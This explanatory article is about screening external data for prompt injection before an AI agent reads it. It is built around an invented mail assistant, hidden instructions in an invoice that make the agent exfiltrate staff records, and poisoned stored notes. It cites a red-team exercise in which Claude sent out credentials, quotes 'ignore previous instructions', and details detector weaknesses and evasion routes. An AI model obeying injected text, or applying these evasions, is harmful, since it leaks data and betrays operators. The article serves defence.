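# Screening external data before it reaches an AI model, and patching the screen when holes are found

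## What a screening layer is and which attacks it faces

A screening layer is software that inspects data before an AI model reads it. Companies put one in front of a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text by continuing the text it receives, because some of that text may come from people who want to misuse the model. These people mainly use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Vendors sell screening layers as AI firewalls, LLM firewalls and input guardrails. The software checks each incoming item, lets it through or holds it back, and raises an alert when something looks dangerous. When someone finds a way past it, its maintainers release a patch, a change to the screen that closes the hole.

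In an invented example, a company's mail assistant reads one million items a day: emails, attachments, the web pages behind links, and the results that other programs return to it. The company is the operator, and it wrote almost none of this material, which engineers call external data. Here the term is broader than usual and also covers the messages employees type to the assistant and the notes it has stored from earlier work, since the operator did not write those either. The assistant is an agent, which means the model can act by calling tools. It can search mailboxes, send mail, open links and file documents. Of the million items, 100 carry an injection.

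Suppose one of the 100 emails looks like a supplier's invoice. It also contains a request to look up staff records and send them to an outside address, written below the sum due in text that the mail program does not display. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices. The assistant reads the email, runs the search, sends the records and files the invoice, but the employee sees only the filed invoice.

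Real attacks look much like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and was meant to make the assistant send an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, it worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user had asked for thorough research across the day's emails. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) reports that the security vendor Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at once. This shows that such emails are in circulation, but not how common they are.

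Data theft is only one possible result of an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, also lists suppressed or falsified information. For example, an attack that makes a mail assistant leave a customer's complaint out of its morning summary does harm even if the assistant sends nothing.

### One stream of text

The weakness comes from how an application builds its model's input. For each task, the mail assistant's software joins the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the email, in that order, into one long input. It cuts this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a likely next token from all of them together. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the sources deserve different levels of trust, yet the same layers of the network process them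 all as a single sequence. No hard boundary separates instructions from data, since even a label such as "the following is an email from outside" is just more text in that sequence.

Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in an email, but the models sometimes fail to do so.

### Who the adversary is

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might type something that makes the mail assistant ignore or reveal the company's standing instructions.

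In an indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the hostile text and a trusted user has the model read it. The invoice is an example. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) calls the user "an innocent bystander" and often the victim. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between direct and indirect injection, according to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that hidden content can mislead the model more easily when the user gives a broad order, such as telling an agent to review all emails and take whatever action they need. Mail assistants are meant to do roughly this kind of work.

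A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its rules forbid, such as directions for making a weapon. As in a direct injection, the adversary is the user, but the target is the safety rules that the developer built into the model, not the operator's application.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the phrase "prompt injection", complained that people used it to mean jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. OpenAI's explainer instead reserves the term for attacks by third parties. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems,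 both count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, notes that companies often promise "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without specifying which attacks they mean.

This matters to a buyer because a detector that its maker has tested only on jailbreaks comes with no evidence of how well it screens invoices from strangers. Blocking a message from a user who is attacking the model mostly inconveniences the attacker, but if a third party hid the attack in an invoice, the user may still need that invoice.

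### From web firewalls to AI firewalls

The word "firewall" in the product names comes from the web application firewall (WAF), which reached the market in the late 1990s. A WAF stands between a website and its visitors and compares each request with known patterns of attack. OWASP CRS's *What is CRS?* describes one set of these patterns, made up of generic signatures for each common category of attack. The firewall checks for them using string matching, regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) and a parser for two kinds of code injection. If someone finds a hole in a site's code, operators can add a firewall rule, called a virtual patch, to block the known attack while programmers fix the code.

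Interested parties disagree about who first applied the idea to language models. Arthur (2023), a maker of AI monitoring tools, announced "the first firewall for large language models" in May 2023 and released it in beta to selected customers. In that announcement, Arthur already named malicious prompts in third-party websites and databases as a threat. But Warner credits the start-up Robust Intelligence in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile on the site of the investment firm Sequoia. Warner says the company had its AI firewall by January 2023.

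The network company Cloudflare followed on 4 March 2024, announcing that it was developing Firewall for AI (Cloudflare, 2024). The design was similar to the older product. Molteni, in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, described software that would scan every request containing a prompt for patterns and signatures of attack, then score it from 1 to 99, with 1 meaning an injection was most likely. Customers would write rules to block or handle requests by score. The prompt analysis was still under development, but customers could already use rate limits and a check for sensitive data in the model's answers. A year later Cloudflare (2025) opened a public beta that focused on finding a customer's AI applications and detecting personal data. Cloudflare made the product generally available in March 2026 as AI Security for Apps. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally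 available* (2026), it runs each prompt through several detection modules, including one for injection, and the customer can block a flagged prompt, log it or return a custom response.

Scanning prompts solves only part of the mail assistant's problem, because the hostile invoice arrives in the mailbox and the employee's prompt is harmless. In TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, the analyst Rik Turner divides LLM firewalls into prompt firewalls for what users type, retrieval firewalls for data the application fetches, and response firewalls for what the model writes. The market is so young that estimates of its size differ widely, from IT-Harvest's $30 million to 360iResearch's $260 million for 2025.

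### Where the analogy fails

SQL, the language of database commands, has a formal grammar, so a parser can check whether the contents of a web form would change the structure of a command, which legitimate entries rarely do. There is no such test for English. "Please send the updated staff list to the address below" could be an ordinary request from the head of personnel or an attack by a stranger. The text alone doesn't show which, because that depends on who is asking and what the user wanted.

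Molteni of Cloudflare, which sells such a screen, wrote that problematic requests are harder to identify in natural language than by matching signatures. Cloudflare added in its 2026 announcement that an AI application has no fixed set of operations to allow or deny. OpenAI says that in its experience the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, and that AI firewalls do not usually catch them. It says detecting these attacks is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives no catch rates for particular products, so this is a judgement from experience and not a measurement.

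David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command separately from the form's contents, so the database engine can never interpret the contents as an instruction. Engineers can't apply the same fix to a language model, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'".

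He also compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so engineers can only make attacks on them less likely and less damaging. He advises that a model processing email from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. A company that followed this advice strictly would lose much of what it wanted the mail assistant for.

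The claim depends on how present models work, and David C presents it as likely. OpenAI came to much the same view that month, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

Screening still has some use despite these limits. David C lists detection as an active line of research, and he recommends logging and monitoring because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, which gives a defender some chance to notice. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A WAF rule is a temporary measure until programmers repair the website, but no equivalent repair is coming for language models, so the maintainers of a screen should expect to keep patching it.

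### The pipeline in outline

For the mail assistant, the work of a screening layer runs as follows.

1. Receive. The layer takes in each item before the model does and records where it came from.
2. Normalise. It converts the item into one standard form, decoding attachments and extracting text that a mail program would not display, so that the check covers everything the model would read.
3. Detect. One or more detectors judge whether the item is hostile. A detector may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples) or a language model with a prompt for the task.
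4. Decide. A policy turns the detectors' results into an action, taking account of the source and of what the agent could do with the item.
5. Pass on or hold. Harmless items go to the model. The layer may sanitise a suspicious one, which means removing the suspicious part and passing on the rest, or quarantine it, which means holding it where no model or agent can read it until someone decides.
6. Log. The layer stores the item's source, the detectors' results and the action.
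7. Alert. It notifies a user or a security team when the event is serious enough to need a person.
8. Patch. When an attack gets through, the maintainers change a rule, a classifier or a threshold, and the next item meets the changed screen.

### Four measures

Suppose that the mail assistant's screen produces these counts in a day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile items | 90 | 10 | 100 |
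| Harmless items | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All items | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of hostile inputs that the screen flags. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the screen flags: 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are hostile. Here it is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a person reviewing the flagged mail would open about 112 items for every real attack. Precision is this low, even though the first two figures look respectable, because harmless mail outnumbers hostile mail by almost ten thousand to one. On a test set of 500 hostile and 500 harmless items, the same screen would flag 450 hostile items and 5 harmless ones, for a precision of 98.9%. A precision figure therefore means little unless it is published with the proportion of hostile items in the data.

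The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. It describes the whole system, whereas recall describes the screen alone. The two measures differ because, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses, an input can contain an injection that the model never follows. If the assistant obeys 5 of the 10 hostile items that get past the screen, and all 5 achieve their aim, the attack success rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. Without the screen, if every item had the same one-in-two chance of success, the rate would be 50%. That comparison assumes that the attacks the screen misses are no more persuasive than the ones it flags. If OpenAI is right that firewalls usually miss the most developed attacks, the 10 that get through will succeed more often than the average attack, and the screen will have helped less than its recall suggests.

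## Listing the inputs and placing the checkpoints

A screen can catch an attack only in text that passes through it, so the engineers building the mail assistant's screen start by listing every path outside text takes to the model.

### Every path into the model

Developers can list the inputs by reading the code that assembles the model's input. For each piece of text, they ask which program put it there and who could have written or changed it before that. They need the second question because a trustworthy program can deliver a stranger's text. *How we contain Claude across products*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it limits the damage its Claude models can do, gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a project's introductory page in which someone has planted instructions.

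A single web page can have several authors. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names malicious sites, third-party content in embedded frames, and user reviews as places where an injection can appear. So even if the company trusts a supplier's website, it has no reason to trust the reviews on it.

Some paths into the model are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as messages. An agent learns what a tool does from a short description by the tool's maker, and that description goes into the model's input with everything else. If the company installs a tool on its own machines, it can read the code and lock the version, but if the tool runs elsewhere, its owner can change it after the company has approved it. Configuration files are also easy to overlook. Anthropic has fixed flaws in its programming agent, Claude Code, that let a project's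 settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It now advises developers to treat loading configuration like a request from the internet.

Employees can also unknowingly introduce an attack. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a routine task, and the employee ran it. The prompt included a request to send login credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. When staff discussed the prompt on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. So a security team's notes about an attack also belong on the list of inputs.

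Published research is an uneven guide to what the list should contain. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and reports that 66% dealt with attacks on what a model takes in, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in how agents act. It also describes attacks through an agent's memory and through messages between agents, which a list that covers only the prompts users type would leave out.

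The table below lists the mail assistant's inputs. In this example, the assistant can search the company's documents, and a second agent, the helper, summarises long attachments for it. "Trust" means how far the assistant should follow instructions it finds in the text.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Trust | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' messages | Employees, and anyone whose text they paste | Medium | Before the model call |
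| Email text | Anyone who knows an address | None | When the mailbox tool returns it |
| Attachments and images | Anyone who knows an address | None | After extracting the text, including text in images |
| Web pages behind links | Site owners, advertisers, reviewers | None | When the browsing tool returns them |
| Company documents | Staff, and outsiders whose files staff have saved | Low | When the document search returns them |
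| Results of other tools | Anyone who can enter data in the program behind the tool | Low | When the tool returns them |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker | Medium for a fixed version, low for a tool that runs elsewhere | When the list of tools loads, and after every change |
| Configuration files | Administrators, and anyone else who can write to the folder | High only if nobody else can | Before any program acts on them |
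| Stored notes | The assistant, using what it has read | That of the least trusted source | When saving and when reloading |
| The helper's summaries | The helper, using the attachments | None | When the helper returns them |

### Where the screen can sit

Five of the ten channels have their checkpoint where a tool returns something, and those five carry nearly all of the million daily items. A screen can be placed in four locations, only some of which cover that point.

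| Place | Can inspect | Misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Requests from users to the application | Mail, pages and files that the application fetches afterwards | One check per user request |
| Gateway in front of the model | The input that the application sends to the model | Files that the application sends only as links, and the origin of unlabelled text | One check per model call |
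| Inside the application | Whatever the developers connect, along with the user, task and source | Any path they forget to connect | One check per connected path, if the model waits |
| Between agent and tools | Each tool result, along with the tool it came from | What users type, and text that loads at the start | One check per tool result |

Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps, the current name of its Firewall for AI, runs at the edge, in Cloudflare's data centres between a customer's users and the customer's application. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* describes how it works. The software first identifies which of the customer's web addresses lead to a language model, partly by response time, since most that do take more than a second to respond. It then locates the prompt in each incoming request and runs all its detectors on it at once. If it doesn't recognise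 the request's format, it scans the whole request, which can cause false alarms over fields that never reach the model. Screening at the edge also gives Cloudflare evidence that isn't available at any other position. For example, it can tell that a suspicious prompt came from an IP address that has also been probing the customer's login page.

For the mail assistant, though, the edge is the wrong place for the main screen, because the hostile invoice doesn't come in with the employee's request. Cloudflare's product is also limited to requests in JSON, a common format for structured data, according to *AI Security for Apps* (last updated in August 2026).

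A gateway is better placed to check tool results because they pass through it on their way to the model, but it may not check all of them. A buyer can't tell whether a gateway would check the invoice just from knowing that it uses Google's detection service, Model Armor, because gateways differ in what they send to the service. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin that usually sends only the last user message, which is harmless in the invoice attack. By default, agentgateway sends the operator's instructions, the messages and the tool results, though an administrator can exclude the tool results. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google's own connection between Model Armor and its agent platform doesn't screen documents or uploaded files, so developers have to send those to Model Armor separately.

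Inside the application, developers know who is asking and where each text came from, but they have to attach the checks themselves. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that in the company's toolkit for building agents, input checks run on the user's first message, and only for the first agent in a chain. Tool checks run before and after each call, but only for tools developers have defined as functions. The toolkit's built-in tools for running commands or operating a computer bypass these checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put checks next to any tool that can change something.

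In Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork (its agent for office work), tool calls pass through proxies that enforce rules on network and file access. The proxies can also use a small, fast model to inspect the results before the main model reads them. Existing security software on employees' computers can't replace this inspection, because Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and Anthropic found that the isolation also kept customers' monitoring tools out.

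A checkpoint's location also determines which clues it can use. In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) built a screen for browsing agents that first checks, in the browser, for text the page hides from human readers. This check can use the page's styling to detect transparent or off-screen text, which a gateway that receives only the extracted words can't do. In the mail assistant, the step that extracts hidden text from the invoice should therefore also record that the text was hidden.

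Lan and Kaul, who work at eBay, also measured what each stage stopped and how long it took, using 677 attacks they created and a set of harmless tasks. The browser check, which ignores text inside images, took an average of 0.06 milliseconds and stopped 13.1% of the attacks. A language model on a server took about 288 milliseconds and stopped another 47.6%. A fixed rule that allowed only approved destinations and types of action stopped another 38.2%, but it also blocked 1.7% of the harmless tasks. Six attacks got through all three stages. Lan and Kaul report that the browser check is about 17,000 times as fast as the server check, but their averages give a ratio of about 4,800. They say their attacks don't represent real traffic, so the delays are more useful to a planner than the catch rates.

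If an employee's request makes the assistant open 40 emails, checking them one after another at 288 milliseconds each would add about 11.5 seconds to the wait. Checking them together would shorten this considerably. The company could also check each email when it arrives and store the verdict. Storing verdicts in advance doesn't work for web pages, because their owners can change them between the check and the time the assistant reads them.

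### Checking tool results before the model reads them

Anthropic decided against relying on a nightly check of the logs, although this would avoid the delay altogether. It argues that once a hostile tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In the invoice attack, the assistant searches the staff records with its own access rights and sends an email, both of which it does routinely.

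The argument is strongest for logs that record only actions. If the company also stored everything the model read, an investigator could find the hidden request and work out what happened, but only after the staff records were gone.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, describes the live check. The application runs the tool, then prompts a small model to check whether the raw result contains instructions that try to redirect the assistant or make it do things the user didn't request. The small model checks only whether such instructions are present, not whether they would work. It returns true or false in a fixed format that the application can act on, and the main model receives the content only if the answer is false.

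Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder version for a mode in which the agent works without asking permission at each step. A detector scans files, web pages, command output and the responses of outside tools before they enter the model's input. If something looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning and passes the result on. A second detector, which never receives the tool results, then checks the riskier actions before the agent takes them. Willison quotes Anthropic's claim that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models in this mode, in a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. That result doesn't show how much of the protection came from the two detectors and how much from the models' own resistance.

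### Whether the model waits

Developers have to decide whether the model waits for the check to finish or starts work while the check runs. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run alongside the model by default. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the check finishes. If the assistant needs half a second to send the staff records and the check needs a full second, the records will be sent before the check can stop it. OpenAI recommends waiting when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high.

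Google takes a middle approach with the agent in its Chrome browser. SecurityWeek reports that the agent's injection detector runs at the same time as the model that plans the next step, but the browser blocks any action based on content the detector has flagged. The mail assistant could likewise read and plan during the check but send nothing until the check is finished.

The company would have to define "action" carefully. Opening a link should count, even though it looks like reading, because a web address can carry private data to the server it names, as Lan and Kaul point out. Saving a note also has to wait for the verdict, since the note would outlast the task. If the verdict is bad, the application should discard the plan along with the email, because the model made the plan after reading the attack.

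In product descriptions, "parallel" can also mean that detectors run at the same time as one another. Cloudflare's detectors work this way, so adding one barely increases the delay unless it is the slowest, but the request still waits for them.

### When the screen itself fails

A detector will eventually crash, time out or receive a file it can't open. The screen can then fail open, letting traffic pass unchecked, or fail closed, stopping traffic.

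By default, several products fail open, meaning they let data through when a check can't run. Google's agent platform skips Model Armor and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for a separate library of checks describes a default that treats a check that can't run as having found nothing. It gives an invalid model name as an example cause, so a typo in the settings could disable a check without anyone noticing. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", even though it lets traffic continue, and calls the stricter setting, which raises an error, "fail-secure".

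Cloudflare's product took a middle course during its beta phase, limiting each analysis to two seconds and then relying on whichever detectors had finished, as Radwan and Deschamps describe in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. The gateway LiteLLM by default blocks any attachment it can't scan, including documents over Model Armor's limit of 4 megabytes. It can also be set to let these attachments through unscanned, but that would be a poor choice for the mail assistant, because a sender could avoid the screen by making an attachment too large to scan.

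If the mail assistant's traffic is spread evenly over the day, a one-hour outage affects about 42,000 items, about four of which carry an injection. A screen that fails open would let all four through, while one that fails closed would hold up all 42,000 items. Employees could still read their own mail, so in most companies the harm from failing closed would be an hour without the assistant's help. That favours failing closed for everything from outside. OpenAI likewise tells developers of agents that do authorised security work to stop the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Whichever the company chooses, the log should record "not checked" as a separate result from "harmless".

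### Labels that travel with the data

The trust levels in the inventory are useful only if the detectors and the model can identify the channel each text came from. The channel is easiest to record where the text enters, and each later step can lose that record.

Anthropic's guide tells developers to deliver third-party content only in tool-result blocks, the part of the model's input set aside for what tools return. They should never put it in the operator's instructions or in the user's text, because Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results with suspicion. For the same reason, developers should keep their own instructions out of these blocks, where the model may ignore them. The guide also advises them to state what the content is and where it came from, and to encode it as JSON. For the invoice, the result might be:

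```json
{
  "source": "inbound_email",
  "sender": "outside the company, identity not verified",
  "contains_hidden_text": true,
  "body": "Invoice 4471. Terms: \"30 days net\". Total due: ..."
}
```

In JSON, a quotation mark ends a piece of text. The encoder puts a backslash before every quotation mark in the email, such as those around "30 days net", so an attacker can't end the body early and make the next sentence look like part of the company's own structure.

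Anthropic says the encoding makes it unambiguous that the email is data. That is true for a program that parses JSON, but a language model reads the label as more text, so the label is strong evidence but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the email as data. The label must also come from the company's software, never from the email, because a sender can write anything in an email, including a claim to be the head of personnel.

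### Memory and sub-agents

Labels are most likely to disappear when an agent rewrites what it has read. For example, the mail assistant might read the hostile invoice on Monday and save a note: "This supplier needs an updated staff list with every payment." The note has no strange sender or hidden text, and it loads every morning. Anthropic warns that an injection in stored memory, a shared folder or the saved state of a long-running agent comes back each time the agent starts, and it expects that checks at the start of a session will need to become more common.

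The company should check each note when the assistant saves it and again when the assistant loads it. When the assistant saves a note, the software still has a record of what the assistant was reading, so it can attach the label "from an outside email" and reject notes that contain orders. By the time the assistant loads the note, the maintainers may have patched the screen, and the newer version may catch what the older one missed.

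The helper that summarises attachments raises a similar problem. Dividing the work can improve security, because the helper can read the hostile text and return only structured facts, such as an invoice's amount, date and account number. This leaves little room for an instruction, although an attacker could still supply a false account number. Anthropic warns that dividing the work weakens security if the main agent trusts the summary more than the raw text because the system's own helper wrote it. An attacker who can influence the helper would then have more influence over the main agent than the original email had.

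Claude Code's auto mode checks sub-agents twice. The first check happens when the main agent delegates a task, and can block the delegation. It has to happen then because the sub-agent receives the main agent's order as if a user had given it, so any task would look authorised within the sub-agent. The second check happens when the sub-agent finishes and reviews everything it did, since something it read may have hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but still delivers them. For the mail assistant, the safer rule is to give each summary the trust level of the least trusted text it draws on and to screen the summary as if it had arrived by email.

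## Building the detectors and setting their thresholds

Once a checkpoint has an item and a label for its source, the screen has to determine whether the item is hostile. It can't do this reliably from the raw item, because the text in a file often differs from the text the model reads.

### Normalising the input

Many emails arrive as HTML, with attachments encoded in base64, which represents any file as ordinary letters and digits. The mail assistant's software decodes both before building the model's input. If the detectors ran before this decoding, they would examine unreadable base64 text and pass on an invoice that contained an instruction to the model. The screen therefore has to normalise data before running the detectors, and it should undo every encoding that the application will undo.

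The safest way to ensure that the screen and the assistant extract the same text is to have them use the same code. If the screen has its own PDF reader, its text may differ slightly from what the assistant's reader extracts, and the model may then read words that no detector has checked. For the same reason, the application should give the model the normalised text instead of going back to the original file. Some files contain other files, so the engineers have to limit how many layers the software unpacks. They should log anything deeper as "not checked".

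Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters. Inside a word, they can stop a search from finding it, so the normaliser should remove them. It can't remove all of them, because correct spelling in Persian and several Indian scripts uses invisible joining characters, and many emoji use them too. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a second defence, in which Meta changed how its detector splits text into tokens so that inserted spaces and broken words are less likely to cause detection errors.

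Text hidden by styling should stay in the normalised version, marked as hidden. Lan and Kaul's browser check blocks such text but makes exceptions for screen-reader labels and for text that a person would see by scrolling down. Without those exceptions, it would flag many ordinary pages.

Some encodings remain after normalisation because the application doesn't decode them, yet a capable model can read them unaided. The screen can't try every possible code on every email. It can instead look for signs of an encoding attack, which Microsoft says its detection service, Prompt Shields, does. The mail assistant's screen could treat a long encoded passage in the body of an invoice as suspicious in itself, since suppliers have little reason to write one.

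### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks an item, or the facts recorded about it, against a condition that someone has written. It returns yes or no, usually in well under a millisecond and with almost no computation.

David C warned that attackers can evade rules about wording by rephrasing. Radwan and Deschamps point out that such rules also don't account for context. A rule that searches for "ignore previous instructions" will flag a security newsletter that warns readers about the phrase.

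Rules do better on text with a formal grammar, such as code. Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of screening tools, includes CodeShield, which searches AI-written code for known security mistakes. On hand-labelled code samples, CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. In Meta's use, a quick scan of about 60 milliseconds is enough for roughly 90% of cases, and the rest go to a deeper analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds.

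English has no such grammar, so the mail assistant's most useful rules check facts about an item, such as whether a message from outside contains hidden text or whether a link displays one address and opens another. The hidden-text rule would catch the hostile invoice but miss the same request in visible text.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier gives each piece of text a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it flags the text. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions.

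Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both versions of their classifier on attacks and harmless prompts from datasets they hadn't used in training. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless English prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of the attacks and the smaller one caught 88.7%. Their older classifier, Prompt Guard 1, caught 21.2%.

The same test shows why a buyer should ask for recall at a stated false-positive rate. Developers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a detector gives a random hostile item a higher score than a random harmless one. Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had 0.980, so by that measure the old version was slightly better. But the AUC covers every possible threshold, including those no company would use to screen mail because they would flag half of all harmless messages.

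On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens (nearly 400 English words), and the smaller takes 19.3. If each of the mail assistant's million daily items were that long, one processor checking them in turn would need 25.7 hours for a day's mail with the larger version and 5.4 hours with the smaller. But the smaller version is weaker in other languages, with an AUC of 0.942 on translated prompts, compared with 0.995 for the larger.

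Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions. Prompt Guard 1 was also meant to detect text that merely redirected an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no access to the user's request. With its narrower scope, Prompt Guard 2 may well miss a politely worded request for the staff list.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested detectors on attacks of this kind. They created 51 hostile bug reports for an agent that repairs software, most of them written like a real developer's complaint. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 46 cases. Prompt Guard 1 flagged three of the reports, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five. Prompt Guard 2 and two versions of Llama Guard, a larger Meta model trained to recognise harmful content, flagged none.

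Meta measured how well the classifier detects the phrasing it was built to detect, so these results don't contradict its 97.5% figure. The mail assistant is more like the repair agent, since both get plausible requests from strangers. A company that relied on Prompt Guard 2 alone would probably stop crude attacks but miss careful ones.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as a detector if developers give it the item and a written description of what to look for. The model needs no extra training and can consider context, including the employee's request and the item's label.

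Przymus and colleagues used a short prompt to tell the model it was protecting an automated repair system and ask it to report anything suspicious. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 24 of the 51 reports, or 47%, the best result of any single detector in the study. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 12. A check cost about $0.0027 with o4-mini and $0.0010 with GPT-4.1-mini. At o4-mini's price, checking all of the mail assistant's million items would cost about $2,700 a day if they were about as long as the bug reports.

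o4-mini also flagged fewer reports when it had to reply in a fixed data structure, 18 of 51 instead of 24. With so few reports, part of the gap may be chance, but a company that follows Anthropic's advice to use a fixed format should test whether the format reduces detections.

LlamaFirewall's judge, AlignmentCheck, examines what the agent does after it has read an item. It receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, and the latest action and the reasoning behind it, then decides whether the action serves the request. In one recorded run, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites, and the judge flagged the agent when it opened an unrelated site. The two checks in that run took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of hijacked runs in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. Small models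 were much worse judges because they raised far more false alarms.

In the invoice attack, AlignmentCheck would have a good chance of detecting that the assistant was searching staff records when an employee had asked it to process invoices. The attacker's wording would matter little. AlignmentCheck would be more likely to miss an attack whose action fits the task, such as paying a real invoice into the wrong account.

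Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested both detectors on AgentDojo, a public test suite of 97 agent tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. They replayed recorded runs of ten models and counted an attack as stopped if a detector flagged the run at any point.

| Screen | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 7.5% | 47.0% |
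| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The agents failed to finish about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. Meta's team calls this loss modest, but an employee would notice it. The attack success rates are probably lower than a company would see in use, because all the attacks followed a single pattern and attackers in recorded runs can't react to the screen.

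Unlike a fixed rule, a language-model judge can be swayed by the text it reads. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) found this when testing two open models against a rule-based screen for gene-editing plans. Meta reduces the risk by withholding tool results from its judge, AlignmentCheck, and running Prompt Guard over what the judge receives. Some risk remains because the agent may repeat the attacker's words in its own reasoning, which AlignmentCheck reads.

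### Long documents and combined scores

Many detectors accept only a limited amount of text. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks prompts for attacks by users and documents for attacks by third parties. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a prompt can have at most 10,000 characters, and customers should split longer texts. TrueFoundry, whose gateway can call the service, warns that longer prompts fail if the customer hasn't turned on splitting.

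The pieces should overlap, since an instruction split between two pieces might look harmless in each. A 10,000-token document becomes 26 pieces if each piece is 512 tokens long and shares 128 tokens with the next. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would take about 2.4 seconds to check them one at a time, and less if it processed several together.

The screen then has to turn 26 scores into one. Averaging them is a mistake, because a single hostile paragraph would disappear among 25 harmless ones. The usual alternative is to take the highest score, so that one bad piece is enough to flag the document. But this gives a long document many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each piece has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, a harmless document of k pieces is flagged with probability

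1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 1% and k = 26, this is 23%. To keep the whole document's rate at 1%, the company would need a threshold that flags only about 0.04% of harmless pieces. Pieces of one document resemble each other, so their errors tend to coincide and the true figure is usually below 23%. Even so, a company that tests its detector on short emails and then uses it on contracts will get more false alarms than it expects.

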